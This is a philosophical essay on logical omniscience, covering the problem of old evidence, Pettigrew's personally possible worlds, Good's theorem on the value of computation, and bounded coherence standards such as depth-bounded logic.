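In this example only one set of weights fits the old credences, so only one plan is acceptable, but many sets fit when all eight worlds are open. A reasoner with the same credences of 1/4, 2/3 and 3/4 who does not yet know what C means might put a weight of 1/4 on the world where only A and B are true, 5/12 on the world where only B and C are true, and 1/3 on the world where only C is true. When they learn that C means "A or B", they have to discard the first and third worlds, and their credence in A falls to 0. With other weights it could rise as high as 3/5. The rule prevents the reasoner's plan from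 conflicting with their credences, but often leaves open how much a discovery should change them.

### Old evidence for new theories

Scientists often learn a new logical fact about evidence they already have. In 1915, Albert Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained a slow shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that the standard theory of credence cannot explain how such evidence supports a theory. If scientists are already certain of the evidence E, then Pr(E) = 1, and their credence in a theory T given E equals their credence in T, so E cannot raise it.

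Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), blames the problem of old evidence on the assumption of logical omniscience. Einstein became more confident in his theory when he discovered that it entailed the known shift in Mercury's perihelion. A logically omniscient scientist could not make such a discovery, because they would see all the consequences of a theory as soon as they thought of it. The assumption therefore distorts the theory of how we learn from observation as well as how we learn mathematics.

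Garber separately asks why Mercury's orbit still counts as evidence today, when hearing about it no longer raises anyone's confidence. He suggests asking how our credence would have changed if we had not known about the orbit. Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), objects that this question may have no good answer. If knowing the evidence once saved someone's life, they would have no credences now without that knowledge. Eells would instead call E evidence for T if learning E raised the person's credence in T at some earlier time.

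To model Einstein's discovery, Garber gives the reasoner a credence in the sentence "T entails E" and treats the sentence as a unit with no internal structure. One condition connects it to logic, namely that the reasoner gives no credence to A being true, A entailing B, and B being false all at once. The reasoner can then learn by conditionalization that T entails E. Pettigrew points out that ruling out the worlds in which T is true and E is false would not be enough, because a reasoner who is certain of E already gives those worlds no credence.

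A numerical example shows how old evidence can then support a theory. Suppose the reasoner is certain of E and gives these credences to the four remaining cases:

- T is true and entails E: 0.2
- T is true and does not entail E: 0.1
- T is false and entails E: 0.2
- T is false and does not entail E: 0.5

The reasoner's initial credence in T is 0.3. When the reasoner learns that T entails E, they discard the cases in which it does not, and their credence in T rises to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. But if the four credences had been 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the same discovery would have lowered the credence in T from 0.3 to 0.25. Both sets of credences satisfy Garber's condition.

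Eells complained that Garber showed how learning an entailment could support a theory but gave little argument that it should. Garber's condition on "A entails B" is also weak because, as he recognized, it would still hold if the phrase meant only "A and B". Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, focused on the missing argument and preferred to talk about new explanations of common knowledge.

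In 2015, Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, replaced entailment with the broader notion of adequate explanation. A theory can adequately explain evidence without entailing it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these versions are either unsound or poorly motivated. *Putting on the Garber Style?* (Howson, 2017) argues that no Garber-style approach can solve the problem of old evidence.

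Garber's diagnosis still seems right, because a scientist can be surprised to find that a theory explains something only if she can be uncertain about what the theory entails. The disagreement is mostly about which credences she should have had before the discovery, and avoiding dominance does not determine them.

### Is the requirement empty?

If people may treat anything they like as possible, perhaps no credences are irrational. Dogramaci (2018) raises this objection in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* against Robert Williams's proposal, which is much like Pettigrew's.

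Williams's *Rational Illogicality* (2018) starts from disputes about which logic is correct. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". Assuming that either L or its negation holds leads to a contradiction. Some philosophers conclude that "L or not L" is not a logical truth, while others keep it and reject another step in the argument. Someone who finds both sides plausible might give "L or not L" a credence of 0.5. Both sides would call this irrational, since each thinks logic requires an extreme credence. Williams considers it reasonable, and requires only that credences be a weighted average over the worlds that, for this person, might be actual.

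Dogramaci doubts that anyone could violate this requirement. Suppose someone has credence 1/2 that it will rain tomorrow, 1/2 that it will snow, and 3/4 that it will do at least one of these. This is a mistake if they have ruled out both happening. But we could always conclude instead that they think both might happen. Dogramaci argues that it is never correct to call someone irrational when we could instead interpret them as leaving one more possibility open.

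Williams suggested in reply that the only possibilities for a person who accepts a particular logic are those the logic allows, even if the person says that others "might" be true. Both philosophers recognize that this brings back the original difficulty, because someone who accepts classical logic and is confident of the Peano axioms would have to be confident of Fermat's last theorem, even if they had never seen a proof.

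Pettigrew answers that ruling out worlds and setting credences are separate processes, so one can fail when the other does not. A logic teacher who has proved a formula many times has ruled out every world in which it is false. If some lapse leaves the teacher with a credence of 0.5 in the formula, that credence is irrational. Even if there is no claim that everyone must be certain of, each person may still have to be certain of some claim.

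This works if there is a fact, independent of a reasoner's credences, about which worlds the reasoner has ruled out. There plainly is such a fact for a program that stores its proved results separately from its credences. It is less clear that there is one for a person, since we usually judge what people have ruled out partly by how confident they are.

Dogramaci prefers to tie the requirements to knowledge, as Hacking originally did. If you are considering two claims and are in a position to know that they are not both true, your credence that one or the other is true should equal the sum of your credences in each. Dogramaci also adds rules for reasoning over time. For example, if you are in a position to know that p is true only if q is, but are less confident of q than of p, you should use that knowledge to raise your credence in q or lower your credence in p. These rules do not require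 omniscience, because no one is in a position to know a remote theorem without a proof.

Williams gives an example of what rules that apply only to known logical facts miss. Sally is certain of A and of "if A then C", but after reading about some supposed counterexamples she is only 80% confident that these two claims guarantee C. She gives C a credence of 0.5. This is clearly too low, because at least 0.8 of her weight is on worlds where C is true. Those rules do not apply to her because she does not know that the inference is valid, but a requirement based on worlds still applies.

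### Does omniscience return?

It is too much to demand certainty in every claim that is true in all logically possible worlds, because a reasoner may not notice that a claim is one of them. The same objection would apply to personally possible worlds if a reasoner could fail to notice that a claim is true in all of them. Pettigrew replies that this cannot happen. A claim is true in all personally possible worlds only if the reasoner's own thinking has ruled out every world in which it is false, and Pettigrew holds that nobody can do this without realizing it.

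The reply is convincing for a single inference but not for several. Suppose someone learns that p implies q, and later learns that q implies r. The first lesson rules out every world in which p is true and q is false, and the second rules out every world in which q is true and r is false. Together they rule out every world in which p is true and r is false, because the second lesson excludes those where q is true and the first excludes those where q is false. The person's credence in p may therefore not exceed their credence in r, even if they have never thought about the two lessons together, which puts them in the position of Schwarz's chess player.

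Combining hundreds of lessons may be hard, even though combining two is easy. If each lesson connects three or more claims, checking whether a given claim is false in any remaining world is a version of the satisfiability problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. So under this requirement, a reasoner need not find new logical connections but must combine at once all the connections they have found.

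Williams accepts that people may be unable to tell that their credences are dominated. The proof that a better set of credences exists does not always show how to find it, and someone who distrusts such proofs may not believe it exists. Williams still calls such a person irrational, because the usual methods for handling uncertainty do not work on credences with the wrong pattern. This position is consistent, but it gives up the idea that made personally possible worlds attractive, that reasoners should be judged only by what they can see from their own perspective.

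Pettigrew could instead say that the person in the example has not ruled out the worlds in which p is true and r is false until they combine the two lessons. This reply requires an account of when reasoning rules out a world, and Pettigrew does not offer a full one. One suggestion is that a thought process rules out a world when it excludes that world and processes of its kind reliably keep the actual world. Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper object that Hacking's approach does not capture what people with limited resources can and cannot infer, and they limit the number of inference steps. Pettigrew regards this as a useful supplement. Pettigrew says that people who don't bother to reason at all are at fault when the expected benefit of reasoning outweighs its drawbacks.

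### A distant digit of π

Someone who understands decimal notation but has not computed the 10^100th digit of π knows that exactly one of ten claims is true, from "the digit is a 0" to "the digit is a 9". They have ruled out all but ten worlds, one for each claim. Their credences in the ten claims are undominated exactly when each is at least 0 and they add up to 1.

A credence of 1/10 in each digit is therefore acceptable, but so is a credence of 0.91 in a 7 and 0.01 in each of the other digits. The equal credences have a squared error of 0.90 whatever the digit is. The lopsided credences have a squared error of about 0.01 if the digit is a 7 and 1.81 if it is not. Neither set has a lower error in every world, so neither dominates the other. Complete certainty that the digit is a 7 is also undominated.

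Equal credences have the smallest worst-case error, so a cautious reasoner might choose them. But minimizing worst-case error is an additional principle, and which credences satisfy it depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Someone with credences only in "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is not a 7" would minimize worst-case error by giving each a credence of 1/2.

Looking at other digits doesn't determine how confident a reasoner should be about the distant digit either. A reasoner might count the first million digits of π and find that about a tenth of them are 7s. This rules out every world in which those digits are different, but leaves worlds with all ten values for the distant digit. Whether the count changes the reasoner's credence about that digit depends on how they weighted the worlds, and accuracy dominance allows any weights. A reasoner who began with all their weight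 on worlds where the distant digit is a 7 can still be certain of this after the count, without violating any of Pettigrew's requirements.

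## When is it irrational not to work out a logical truth?

Pettigrew holds that it is irrational not to work out a logical truth when the expected benefit of working it out outweighs the drawbacks. Pettigrew also requires reasoners to be coherent over the personally possible worlds, which are those they have not yet ruled out. This requirement is easiest to meet for someone who never thinks, so Pettigrew needs some rule of the first kind as well. To explain what is wrong with never thinking, Pettigrew follows Hacking in using a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967.

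### What a computation is worth

According to Good's theorem, someone who can learn something for free before choosing between several options should expect to do at least as well by learning it, and better if it might change their choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the result in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

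Suppose for now that the reasoner's credences give a probability c(w) to every personally possible world w. The information will reveal which of the groups of worlds E₁, E₂, ..., Eₖ contains the actual one. Write u(a, w) for the utility of option a in world w, a number that measures how good the outcome is. Let a₀ be the option with the highest expected utility now, and let aᵢ be the option with the highest expected utility once the reasoner has learned Eᵢ and conditionalized on it. Then

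Σ_w c(w) u(a₀, w) ≤ Σ_i Σ_{w in Eᵢ} c(w) u(aᵢ, w).

The left side is the expected utility of choosing now, and the right side is the expected utility of learning first. Within each group Eᵢ, no option has a higher expected utility than aᵢ, so a₀ does no better than aᵢ there. Adding up the groups proves the inequality.

Acquiring logical information takes time and effort. If this lowers the reasoner's utility by r, Pettigrew holds that they must acquire the information whenever r is less than the right side of the inequality minus the left.

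Suppose a reasoner will win $10 for correctly guessing whether a program returns zero, and has a credence of 0.7 that it does. Guessing "zero" now is worth $7 in expectation. Running the program first guarantees a correct guess, worth $10, so the run is worth up to $3. If the run costs $1, guessing without it is irrational by Pettigrew's standard, but if it costs $5, the reasoner should just guess.

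A computation that can't change the guess doesn't increase the expected winnings here. Suppose a quick check of the code would raise the credence to 0.9 with probability 1/3 and lower it to 0.6 with probability 2/3. The reasoner would guess "zero" in both cases, so the expected winnings would stay at $7. If the check would instead move the credence to 0.9 with probability 0.6 and to 0.4 with probability 0.4, the reasoner would switch to "not zero" after the second result, and the expected winnings would rise to 0.6 × $9 + 0.4 × $6 = $7.80.

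There is also a version of the theorem for accuracy. Let I(c, w) be the inaccuracy of credences c in world w, by a strictly proper measure such as squared error, and let cᵢ be the credences after learning Eᵢ. Then

Σ_w c(w) I(c, w) ≥ Σ_i Σ_{w in Eᵢ} c(w) I(cᵢ, w).

By this standard, even the check that could not change the guess has some value. A credence of 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The check lowers this to 1/3 × 0.09 + 2/3 × 0.24 = 0.19, and running the program would lower it to 0. The reasoner needs an exchange rate between accuracy and money to decide whether an improvement of 0.02 justifies the effort, and Pettigrew leaves the choice of rate open.

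Schwarz warns in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem is false without its presuppositions, such as that learning does not itself alter the payoffs. If the organizers cancel the prize for anyone who runs the program, running it forfeits $7.

A more serious limitation is that the expected gain depends on the reasoner's own credences, so an overconfident reasoner will see little value in thinking. Someone with a credence of 0.99 that the program returns zero would pay at most 10 cents to run it, and someone who is certain would pay nothing, even if the program returns 5. The theorem can show that a reasoner thinks less than their own credences justify, but it can't correct unreasonable credences.

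### When credences do not settle the value

Most reasoners have credences in some claims but not in every personally possible world. As the last section showed, many weightings of the worlds may then fit the same credences, and these can give the same computation different values.

Suppose the reasoner also has a credence of 0.5 in a lemma about the program, but has no view on how the lemma bears on whether the program returns zero. The credence that the lemma is true and the program returns zero could be anything from 0.2 to 0.5. If it is 0.35, the two claims are independent, and settling the lemma is worth nothing. If it is 0.5, proving the lemma would make the reasoner certain that the program returns zero, while disproving it would lower the credence in zero to 0.4 and change the guess. The expected winnings would then be $8, so settling the lemma would be worth $1.

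Under Pettigrew's rule, a reasoner's credences require an option only if it is best on every weighting that fits those credences. So this reasoner never has to spend anything on the lemma. But running the program is worth $3 on every weighting, because its value depends only on the credence of 0.7.

The rule also needs care, because Good's inequality holds only if we evaluate a plan with the same weights the reasoner used to make it. Suppose the reasoner gives a weight of 0.5 to worlds where both claims are true, and so plans to guess "not zero" if the lemma is false. If we evaluate this plan with a weight of 0.2 instead, its expected winnings are only $2, far less than those from guessing at once.

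This approach has the advantage of not requiring a sharp line between obvious and subtle logical truths. Pettigrew would call a competent person irrational for doubting that "neither A nor B" implies "not A", because the implication takes almost no effort to see. A logic teacher may be irrational to doubt a law that a first-year student may reasonably doubt, since deriving it would take the student much more effort.

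### The cost of deciding whether to think

To apply Pettigrew's rule, a reasoner has to estimate what a computation is worth, but making that estimate also takes computation. Savage saw this problem when he discussed betting on a remote digit of π. He asked whether his theory could allow for the resources that thinking uses, "or would that entail paradox?" Hacking noted that the problem is entirely general and not specific to π.

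Suppose the run is equally likely to cost $1 or $5, and for 50 cents the reasoner can find out which. Without this information, running the program is worth $10 minus an average cost of $3, the same $7 as guessing now. With it, the reasoner would run the program if it costs $1 and guess if it costs $5, and would expect ($9 + $7)/2 = $8, or $7.50 after paying for the information. So the information is worth buying. But we treated the arithmetic behind this conclusion as free. If it had a cost, the reasoner would have to work out whether the arithmetic was worth doing, which would take more arithmetic, and so on without end.

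Metareasoning is computer scientists' term for reasoning about which computations to perform. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a decision-theoretic approach to it in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and in their book *Do the Right Thing*. Liu's *Rational Metareasoning* (1999), which summarizes a chapter of the book, gives two reasons not to compute: the result may not be worth the time it takes, or it may make no difference to what one does.

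A program could go wrong by applying these tests to one computation at a time. Suppose that if the check that would move the credence to 0.9 or 0.6 gives 0.6, a second check would move it to 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability. The first check alone is worth nothing, so a reasoner who looks only one step ahead would never run it. Yet a reasoner who runs it, and then runs the second if the first lowers their credence, expects to win 1/3 × $9 + 2/3 × $8, or about $8.33. Considering whole sequences of computations avoids this mistake, but there are so many sequences that choosing the best one is usually harder than the original problem.

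The practical way to stop the regress is to use a rule that takes little computation, without deliberating about it each time. A reasoner can learn such a rule in advance and spread the computation this takes over many decisions. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) tested an early method of this kind on three problems: when to stop computing, how to divide computation between competing options, and how to plan. It performed near-optimally on all three. In a simulated emergency, it was useful even after they accounted for the resources the metareasoning used.

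A habit of this kind makes the regress harmless in practice, but it raises a difficulty for Pettigrew's account, which judges people from their own limited perspective. The reasoner's credences imply that a run is worth $3, but the reasoner may not have drawn that conclusion. It seems more reasonable to criticize them for a habit that leads to poor results over many decisions than for failing to evaluate an inequality they have never considered.

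### Must an ideal reasoner know all of logic?

Philosophers who accept that people may be ignorant of logic still disagree about whether an ideally rational reasoner could be ignorant of it. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, defends the asymmetry thesis that rationality requires omniscience and infallibility about logic but not about the empirical world.

One of Smithies's arguments imagines a demon who deceives people by making false things seem true. A victim can be wrong about their surroundings and still be perfectly rational, but a victim who comes to believe contradictions because they seem true has lost some of their rationality. The philosopher David Christensen gives another argument, in which Kelly knows that she is near a grizzly cub and that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, but fails to conclude that she is in danger. Cherry also fails to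 conclude that Kelly is in danger, but only because Cherry doesn't know about the cub. Only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen argues that removing every mistake like Kelly's would result in logical omniscience.

Smithies traces the asymmetry to what justifies each kind of belief. Experience justifies beliefs about the world, but it can mislead. Logical truths themselves justify belief in them, so everyone always has conclusive justification for believing every logical truth, although people often can't use it.

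This sounds far too demanding for humans, and Smithies agrees that ordinary standards of rationality are lower. Someone who has checked a long proof several times should still not bet their house against a nickel that it is correct. People also shouldn't try to get their credences as close as possible to the ideal ones. A person who is given 50 theorems and 50 refutable sentences, and can't tell which are which, should give each a credence of 0.5, because anything else would be guesswork. Smithies thinks people approach the ideal by reasoning better.

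Skipper argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* that even an ideal reasoner may have to doubt a logical truth. Suppose Dr. Smart, a brilliant logician, writes a correct proof of a logical truth L, then learns that she has taken a drug that probably impaired her reasoning while she wrote it. She in fact never makes logical mistakes, but she has no independent reason to think she is immune to the drug, because the reliability of her own mind is an empirical matter. To remain certain of L, she would have to dismiss good evidence of impairment without grounds, which Skipper considers dogmatic.

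Smithies replies that an ideal reasoner in this position should think that her proof is probably flawed but that L is certainly true. Skipper objects that she would then have to believe she had been remarkably lucky. If flawed proofs reach true conclusions half the time, the chance that ten in a row do so is about 1 in 1,000, yet she would have to believe that this had happened to her. Christensen accepts that Dr. Smart must violate some ideal, whether by doubting logic, ignoring her evidence, or holding a belief she thinks she shouldn't hold. Skipper answers that the example was persuasive because it seemed clear that the ideal to give up was certainty about logic, and suggests instead that logic limits how we may reason but not which beliefs we may end up with.

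Skipper's argument is convincing if evidence about our own reliability should affect our beliefs about logic. Skipper assumes this, and some philosophers deny it.

Dogramaci rejects the demand for omniscience for a different reason. An ideally rational person obeys every norm of rationality perfectly, but "Calculate faster!" is not one of those norms. Someone who counted the jellybeans in every jar at enormous speed would be an ideal counter, but nobody is obliged to do that. So we have no reason to assume that a perfectly rational person has unlimited memory or speed.

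Dogramaci's own account builds on a proposal by Gilbert Harman, who warned against cluttering the mind with trivial consequences. A person must believe a consequence of what they know only if they are, or ought to be, interested in it, and only if it is either a simple consequence or one they recognize. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, and the inference takes one step, so she is at fault. Most people have no such interest in Fermat's last theorem, and its proof is very complicated. Dogramaci therefore thinks that Smithies is too quick to infer that a person who has justification for a belief is required to hold it.

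Christensen compares ideal rationality to ideal chess, which is also beyond any human. Dogramaci replies that a chess player has to make a move, while a believer can decline to form an opinion. This reply doesn't help someone who must guess what a program returns, since they have to choose an answer and are as interested in it as Kelly is. They are excused for not working it out because it is not a simple consequence of what they know.

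Pettigrew derives omniscience only for reasoners who can acquire logical knowledge instantly and at no cost. By Good's theorem, they must then acquire all of it, though gathering empirical evidence may still cost too much. But Dr. Smart's case shows that the reasoner must also trust the result of their thinking. If a computer gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, running the program is worth $2 instead of $3, and even a free run leaves the reasoner uncertain. Running it again would help if the errors were independent, but a drug might spoil every attempt.

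### A reasoner that always pays

Suppose the program returns zero, and a reasoner guesses "zero" with a credence of 0.7 but never runs it. The accounts give different verdicts on this reasoner. Smithies argues only for omniscience about logic, but expects the argument to extend to arithmetic, and so to cases like this one.

| Account | If the run costs 10 cents | If the run costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
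| Smithies | Falls short of the ideal | Falls short of the ideal, but may be reasonable by ordinary standards |
| Skipper | Uncertainty alone is no fault | Uncertainty alone is no fault |
| Dogramaci | No fault in the credence, since the answer is not a simple consequence | The same |
| Pettigrew | Irrational not to run it | Rational not to run it |

Refusing to spend 10 cents for an expected gain of $3 is clearly a mistake. Skipper and Dogramaci find no fault in the credence itself, so they need a separate rule to call the refusal a bad practical decision. The uncertainty falls short of Smithies's ideal however much it would cost to resolve, so the ideal can't help a reasoner with a limited budget choose which computations to pay for.

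Pettigrew's rule helps a reasoner decide whether to work out a logical truth, and it never leads to omniscience for a reasoner who uses up resources at every step. No realistic prize would justify the computation needed to find the 10^100th digit of π, so such a reasoner can remain uncertain about that digit forever without being irrational.

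## Can coherence be required only as far as the reasoner has reasoned?

Yes, a standard can require credences to respect only the implications that the reasoner has proved, or only those with short or simple proofs. Mercier and colleagues proved that no computer program can have fully coherent credences about arithmetic, so programs need some weaker standard. Pettigrew says little about when a piece of reasoning rules out a world, and proofs could fill that gap. But none of these standards favors a particular credence that the 10^100th digit of π is a 7.

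Two small programs make the standards easier to compare. Program F takes two yes-or-no inputs, p and q, and returns q. Program G takes the same inputs and returns yes if p and q are both true, or if p is false and q is true. G looks more complicated, but it returns yes exactly when q is true, so the two programs always return the same answer. Suppose someone has run both on the same inputs, which the reasoner has not seen. The reasoner has a credence of 0.6 that F returned yes and 0.3 that G did. Full coherence requires these credences to be equal.

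### Implications the reasoner has proved

Good's 1950 rule for equivalent claims, which binds only once the reasoner has seen the equivalence, extends to all the probability axioms. *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* gives a version called relative coherence:

- Every credence is between 0 and 1.
- If the reasoner has found that "not A" leads to a contradiction, Pr(A) = 1.
- If the reasoner has found that A and B contradict each other, Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B).

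The argument for these axioms is a Dutch book in which the bookmaker knows no more logic than the reasoner. Until someone proves that F and G are equivalent, the bookmaker cannot safely profit from the reasoner's credences of 0.6 in F and 0.3 in G. After the proof, the bookmaker can sell the reasoner a $1 bet on F for 60 cents, buy one on G for 30 cents, and keep 30 cents whatever the programs returned.

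It may be impossible to satisfy the axioms if some of the findings are wrong. Suppose the reasoner has "proved" A, "proved" B, and "proved" that they contradict each other. The credence in "A or B" would then have to be 2. If the findings are all correct and the underlying theory is consistent, the axioms can be satisfied, because any fully coherent credences also satisfy these weaker axioms.

Relative coherence places no constraints on a reasoner who never proves anything, and it doesn't explain how to assign credences. Christiano's report for MIRI, *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics* (2014), works toward a fuller method. It presents a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences of first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", and updates them on observations. The main difficulty was to relax logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner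 while still allowing useful inferences. Christiano also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure that constrains what we observe. On this view, a calculator's display can be evidence about an abstract fact of arithmetic, much as a thermometer's reading is evidence about the weather.

### A finite stock of sentences

In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), Gaifman returned to the subject and defined probabilities relative to a finite set of sentences, requiring coherence only within that set. The reasoner's credences need not respect a proof that requires a sentence outside it. If the set contains "F returned yes" and "G returned yes" but nothing about the inputs, the reasoner may give the two sentences credences of 0.6 and 0.3. Once the reasoner adds the sentences needed to prove the programs equivalent, those credences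 are no longer acceptable.

Garber also restricted the language, but allowed every sentence built from certain basic ones, including tautologies far too long for anyone to recognize. A finite set of sentences avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the set. In Elga and Rayo (2021), *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, the choice depends largely on the person's attention. They represent one state of mind by a family of credence functions, each tied to a condition under which the person makes choices. As the person's attention shifts, new batches of "obvious" logical information become available.

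This plausibly describes how people think, but it means a person's credence in a sentence can depend on what else they are thinking about. A bookmaker who can steer the conversation might sell them a bet at 60 cents while they have one set of sentences in mind and buy it back at 30 cents while they have another.

### Counting inference steps

Skipper and Bjerring show in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that we can't require credences to respect only obvious implications by building that requirement into the worlds the reasoner considers. Suppose each of these worlds must respect every one-step inference. If A implies B, a chain of simple steps leads from A to B. A world where A is true must then make each sentence in the chain true, including B. The worlds must therefore respect every implication, however long its proof.

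Skipper and Bjerring therefore allow the reasoner's worlds to be arbitrarily illogical, and place their conditions on how credences can change through reasoning. Given a set R of inference rules and a number n of steps that the reasoner can perform, a sentence A "n-entails" B if one can infer B from A with at most n uses of the rules. For instance, if R contains only the rule for taking a conjunction apart, it takes two steps to get from "(A and B) and (A and B)" to A. Two short inferences may add up to one that is too long, so A may n-entail B, and B may n-entail C, without A n-entailing C.

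They model a world as a list of sentences that may be incomplete or contradictory. Suppose the reasoner divides their confidence about F and G among three incomplete worlds:

- A world that contains only "q" has a weight of 0.6.
- A world that contains only "(p and q) or (not p and q)" has a weight of 0.3.
- A world that contains only "not q" has a weight of 0.1.

This gives the credences of 0.6 for F and 0.3 for G. Reasoning adds sentences to a world but leaves its weight unchanged. After a few steps, the reasoner can add "q" to the second world and G's condition to the first, which raises both credences to 0.9.

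Skipper and Bjerring prove that if A n-entails B and the reasoner has credence x in A, some reasoning of at most n steps would give the reasoner a credence of at least x in B. They also prove that the reasoner can become certain of any tautology provable in n steps. To make this work, they had to change the definition of conditional credence, because "A and B" may be missing from a world that contains both A and B. They define the credence in A given B as the weight of worlds containing both sentences divided by the weight of worlds containing B.

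These theorems guarantee only that a suitable line of reasoning exists. If a reasoner has 100 possible moves at each step, there are 10^40 possible sequences of 20 steps. Someone who can easily carry out 20 steps may have no realistic chance of finding a suitable sequence.

Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the theory describes what people can infer but not what they should infer. A reasoner who never compares F with G may keep credences of 0.6 and 0.3 forever. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if people are obliged to do only what they can, limits on their abilities limit their obligations. They add that a formal theory shouldn't specify which inferences people should make, just as it doesn't specify which evidence they should collect. They also share Harman's worry about cluttering the mind. Their reply seems right, but the theory still needs something like Pettigrew's rule about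 when thinking is worthwhile.

### Counting nested case distinctions

Depth-bounded logic measures how hard an inference is by how many levels of nested suppositions it requires. It separates the information a reasoner actually has from "virtual" information, which the reasoner only supposes.

At depth 0, the reasoner may use simple rules for "and", "or" and "not", such as inferring q from "p or q" and "not p", but may not suppose anything. At depth 1, the reasoner may suppose that a statement is true, then suppose that it is false, and accept whatever follows at depth 0 in both cases. In general, a conclusion follows at depth k if, for some statement, the conclusion follows at depth k − 1 both when we add the statement to the premises and when we add its negation. The statement must be a premise, the conclusion, or a part of one of these.

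To see how this works, consider the inference to q from "p implies q" and "not-p implies q". We can write these premises as "not p or q" and "p or q". At depth 0 the reasoner is stuck, because to use an "or" they need to know that one side of it is false. One case distinction is enough:

1. Suppose p. Then "not p" is false, so the premise "not p or q" gives q.
2. Suppose not p. Then the premise "p or q" gives q.
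3. Since q follows in both cases, conclude q.

A puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque has the same structure. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, and it can be derived at depth 1. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who isn't. If she isn't, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Many people answer that there is no way to tell, since they don't know whether Anne is married.

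Some inferences need a supposition within a supposition. For example, the premises might be that r is true if p and q are both true, if only p is, if only q is, and if neither is. To infer r, the reasoner can suppose p and, within that case, consider q and not q separately, then do the same for not p. This takes depth 2. With m basic statements, depth m is always enough, because the reasoner can go through every combination of their truth values.

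D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay show in *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics* that each fixed depth is tractable and that the series of logics converges to classical propositional logic. A simple search method shows why each fixed depth is tractable. Suppose the premises and conclusion have N parts in total. A depth-0 check is fast because it considers only these parts and their negations. For a depth-1 check, a program can try each of the N parts as the supposition and run two depth-0 checks for each, or 2N in total. For depth k, it runs at most (2N)^k depth-0 checks. If N is 100, this is 200 checks at depth 1, 40,000 at depth 2 and 8 million at depth 3.

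For any fixed k, this number grows only as a power of N, so the procedure runs in polynomial time. It can still be impractical, since at depth 10 it could require about 10^23 checks. If the depth increases with the number of basic statements, as full classical logic requires, the bound is no longer polynomial.

The method also works for some other logics. In *Tractable depth-bounded approximations to First-Degree Entailment*, D'Agostino and Solares-Rojas apply it to a logic that is useful for reasoning from inconsistent information because a contradiction does not imply everything.

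### Beliefs with limited depth

Baldi, D'Agostino and Hosni (2020), in *Depth-Bounded Approximations of Probability*, use the same idea to define degrees of belief. The reasoner starts with weights, adding up to 1, on the pieces of information they have. Belief in a claim is the total weight of the pieces from which the claim follows at depth 0, and the claim's plausibility is the total weight of those from which its negation does not follow at depth 0. Belief and plausibility are lower and upper bounds on the credence. To go one level deeper, the reasoner divides individual pieces of information into two cases each and splits each piece's weight between its cases.

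The weights are again 0.6 on "q", 0.3 on "(p and q) or (not p and q)" and 0.1 on "not q". At depth 0, the lower and upper bounds are 0.6 and 0.9 for F, and 0.3 and 0.9 for G. The lower bounds differ because neither program's condition follows from the other's without a case distinction. If the reasoner distinguishes p from not p, both conditions follow in every case derived from the first two formulas. All four bounds then become 0.9, however the reasoner splits the weights among those cases.

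A reasoner with no information has a depth-0 belief of 0 in "p", in "not p", and even in "p or not p", which violates the ordinary axioms. One case distinction raises the belief in "p or not p" to 1. *Depth-bounded Belief functions* (Baldi and Hosni, 2020) shows that the bounds on classical measures of uncertainty tighten as depth increases.

At low depths, the bounds can depend on which case distinction the reasoner makes. In an example by Baldi and colleagues, the reasoner assesses "α or β". If it distinguishes only α from not α, with equal weights, its belief is 0.5. If it distinguishes only β from not β, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, its belief is 0.4. If it makes both distinctions, in either order, and gives a weight of 0.3 to the case where both α and β are false, its belief is 0.7.

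Baldi and colleagues consider only the choices of distinctions that settle as many of the reasoner's questions as possible, because they want to describe how a limited reasoner should weigh uncertainty, not how people do. This assumes that the reasoner uses its limited resources well. Under certain conditions, this restriction allows a program to check in polynomial time whether any beliefs of this kind satisfy a given list of numerical constraints. No known polynomial-time method does this for ordinary probabilities.

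*A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) identifies when a series of such beliefs can approximate a probability function, and shows that reasoning is tractable under some restrictions. *Logical Approximations of Qualitative Probability* (Baldi and Hosni, 2021) extends the approach to comparisons, such as judging one claim more likely than another without giving either a number.

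### Measuring how incoherent credences are

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane kept the ordinary axioms but measured how badly credences violate them. Their measure uses the loss that a bookmaker can guarantee to someone who bets according to those credences. Doubling every bet would double this loss, so they divided it by a measure of the size of the bets. In one version, they divided by the total of the stakes, where a bet's stake is the amount it pays if it wins.

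A reasoner with credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation is certain to lose 20 cents on two $1 bets, so the incoherence is 0.20/2 = 0.10. With credences of 0.51 and 0.51, it is only 0.01. In this version, the incoherence is also the smallest number for which changing each credence by at most that amount can make them coherent. For example, lowering both 0.6s by 0.10 makes them coherent. The credences of 0.6 for F and 0.3 for G have an incoherence of 0.15, since we can move both to 0.45.

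Degrees of incoherence are useful for a reasoner who can't remove all of their incoherence at once, because the usual rules may work badly for such a reasoner. *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?* (Staffel 2017) shows that people with imperfect credences don't always do best by forming new ones as an ideal reasoner would.

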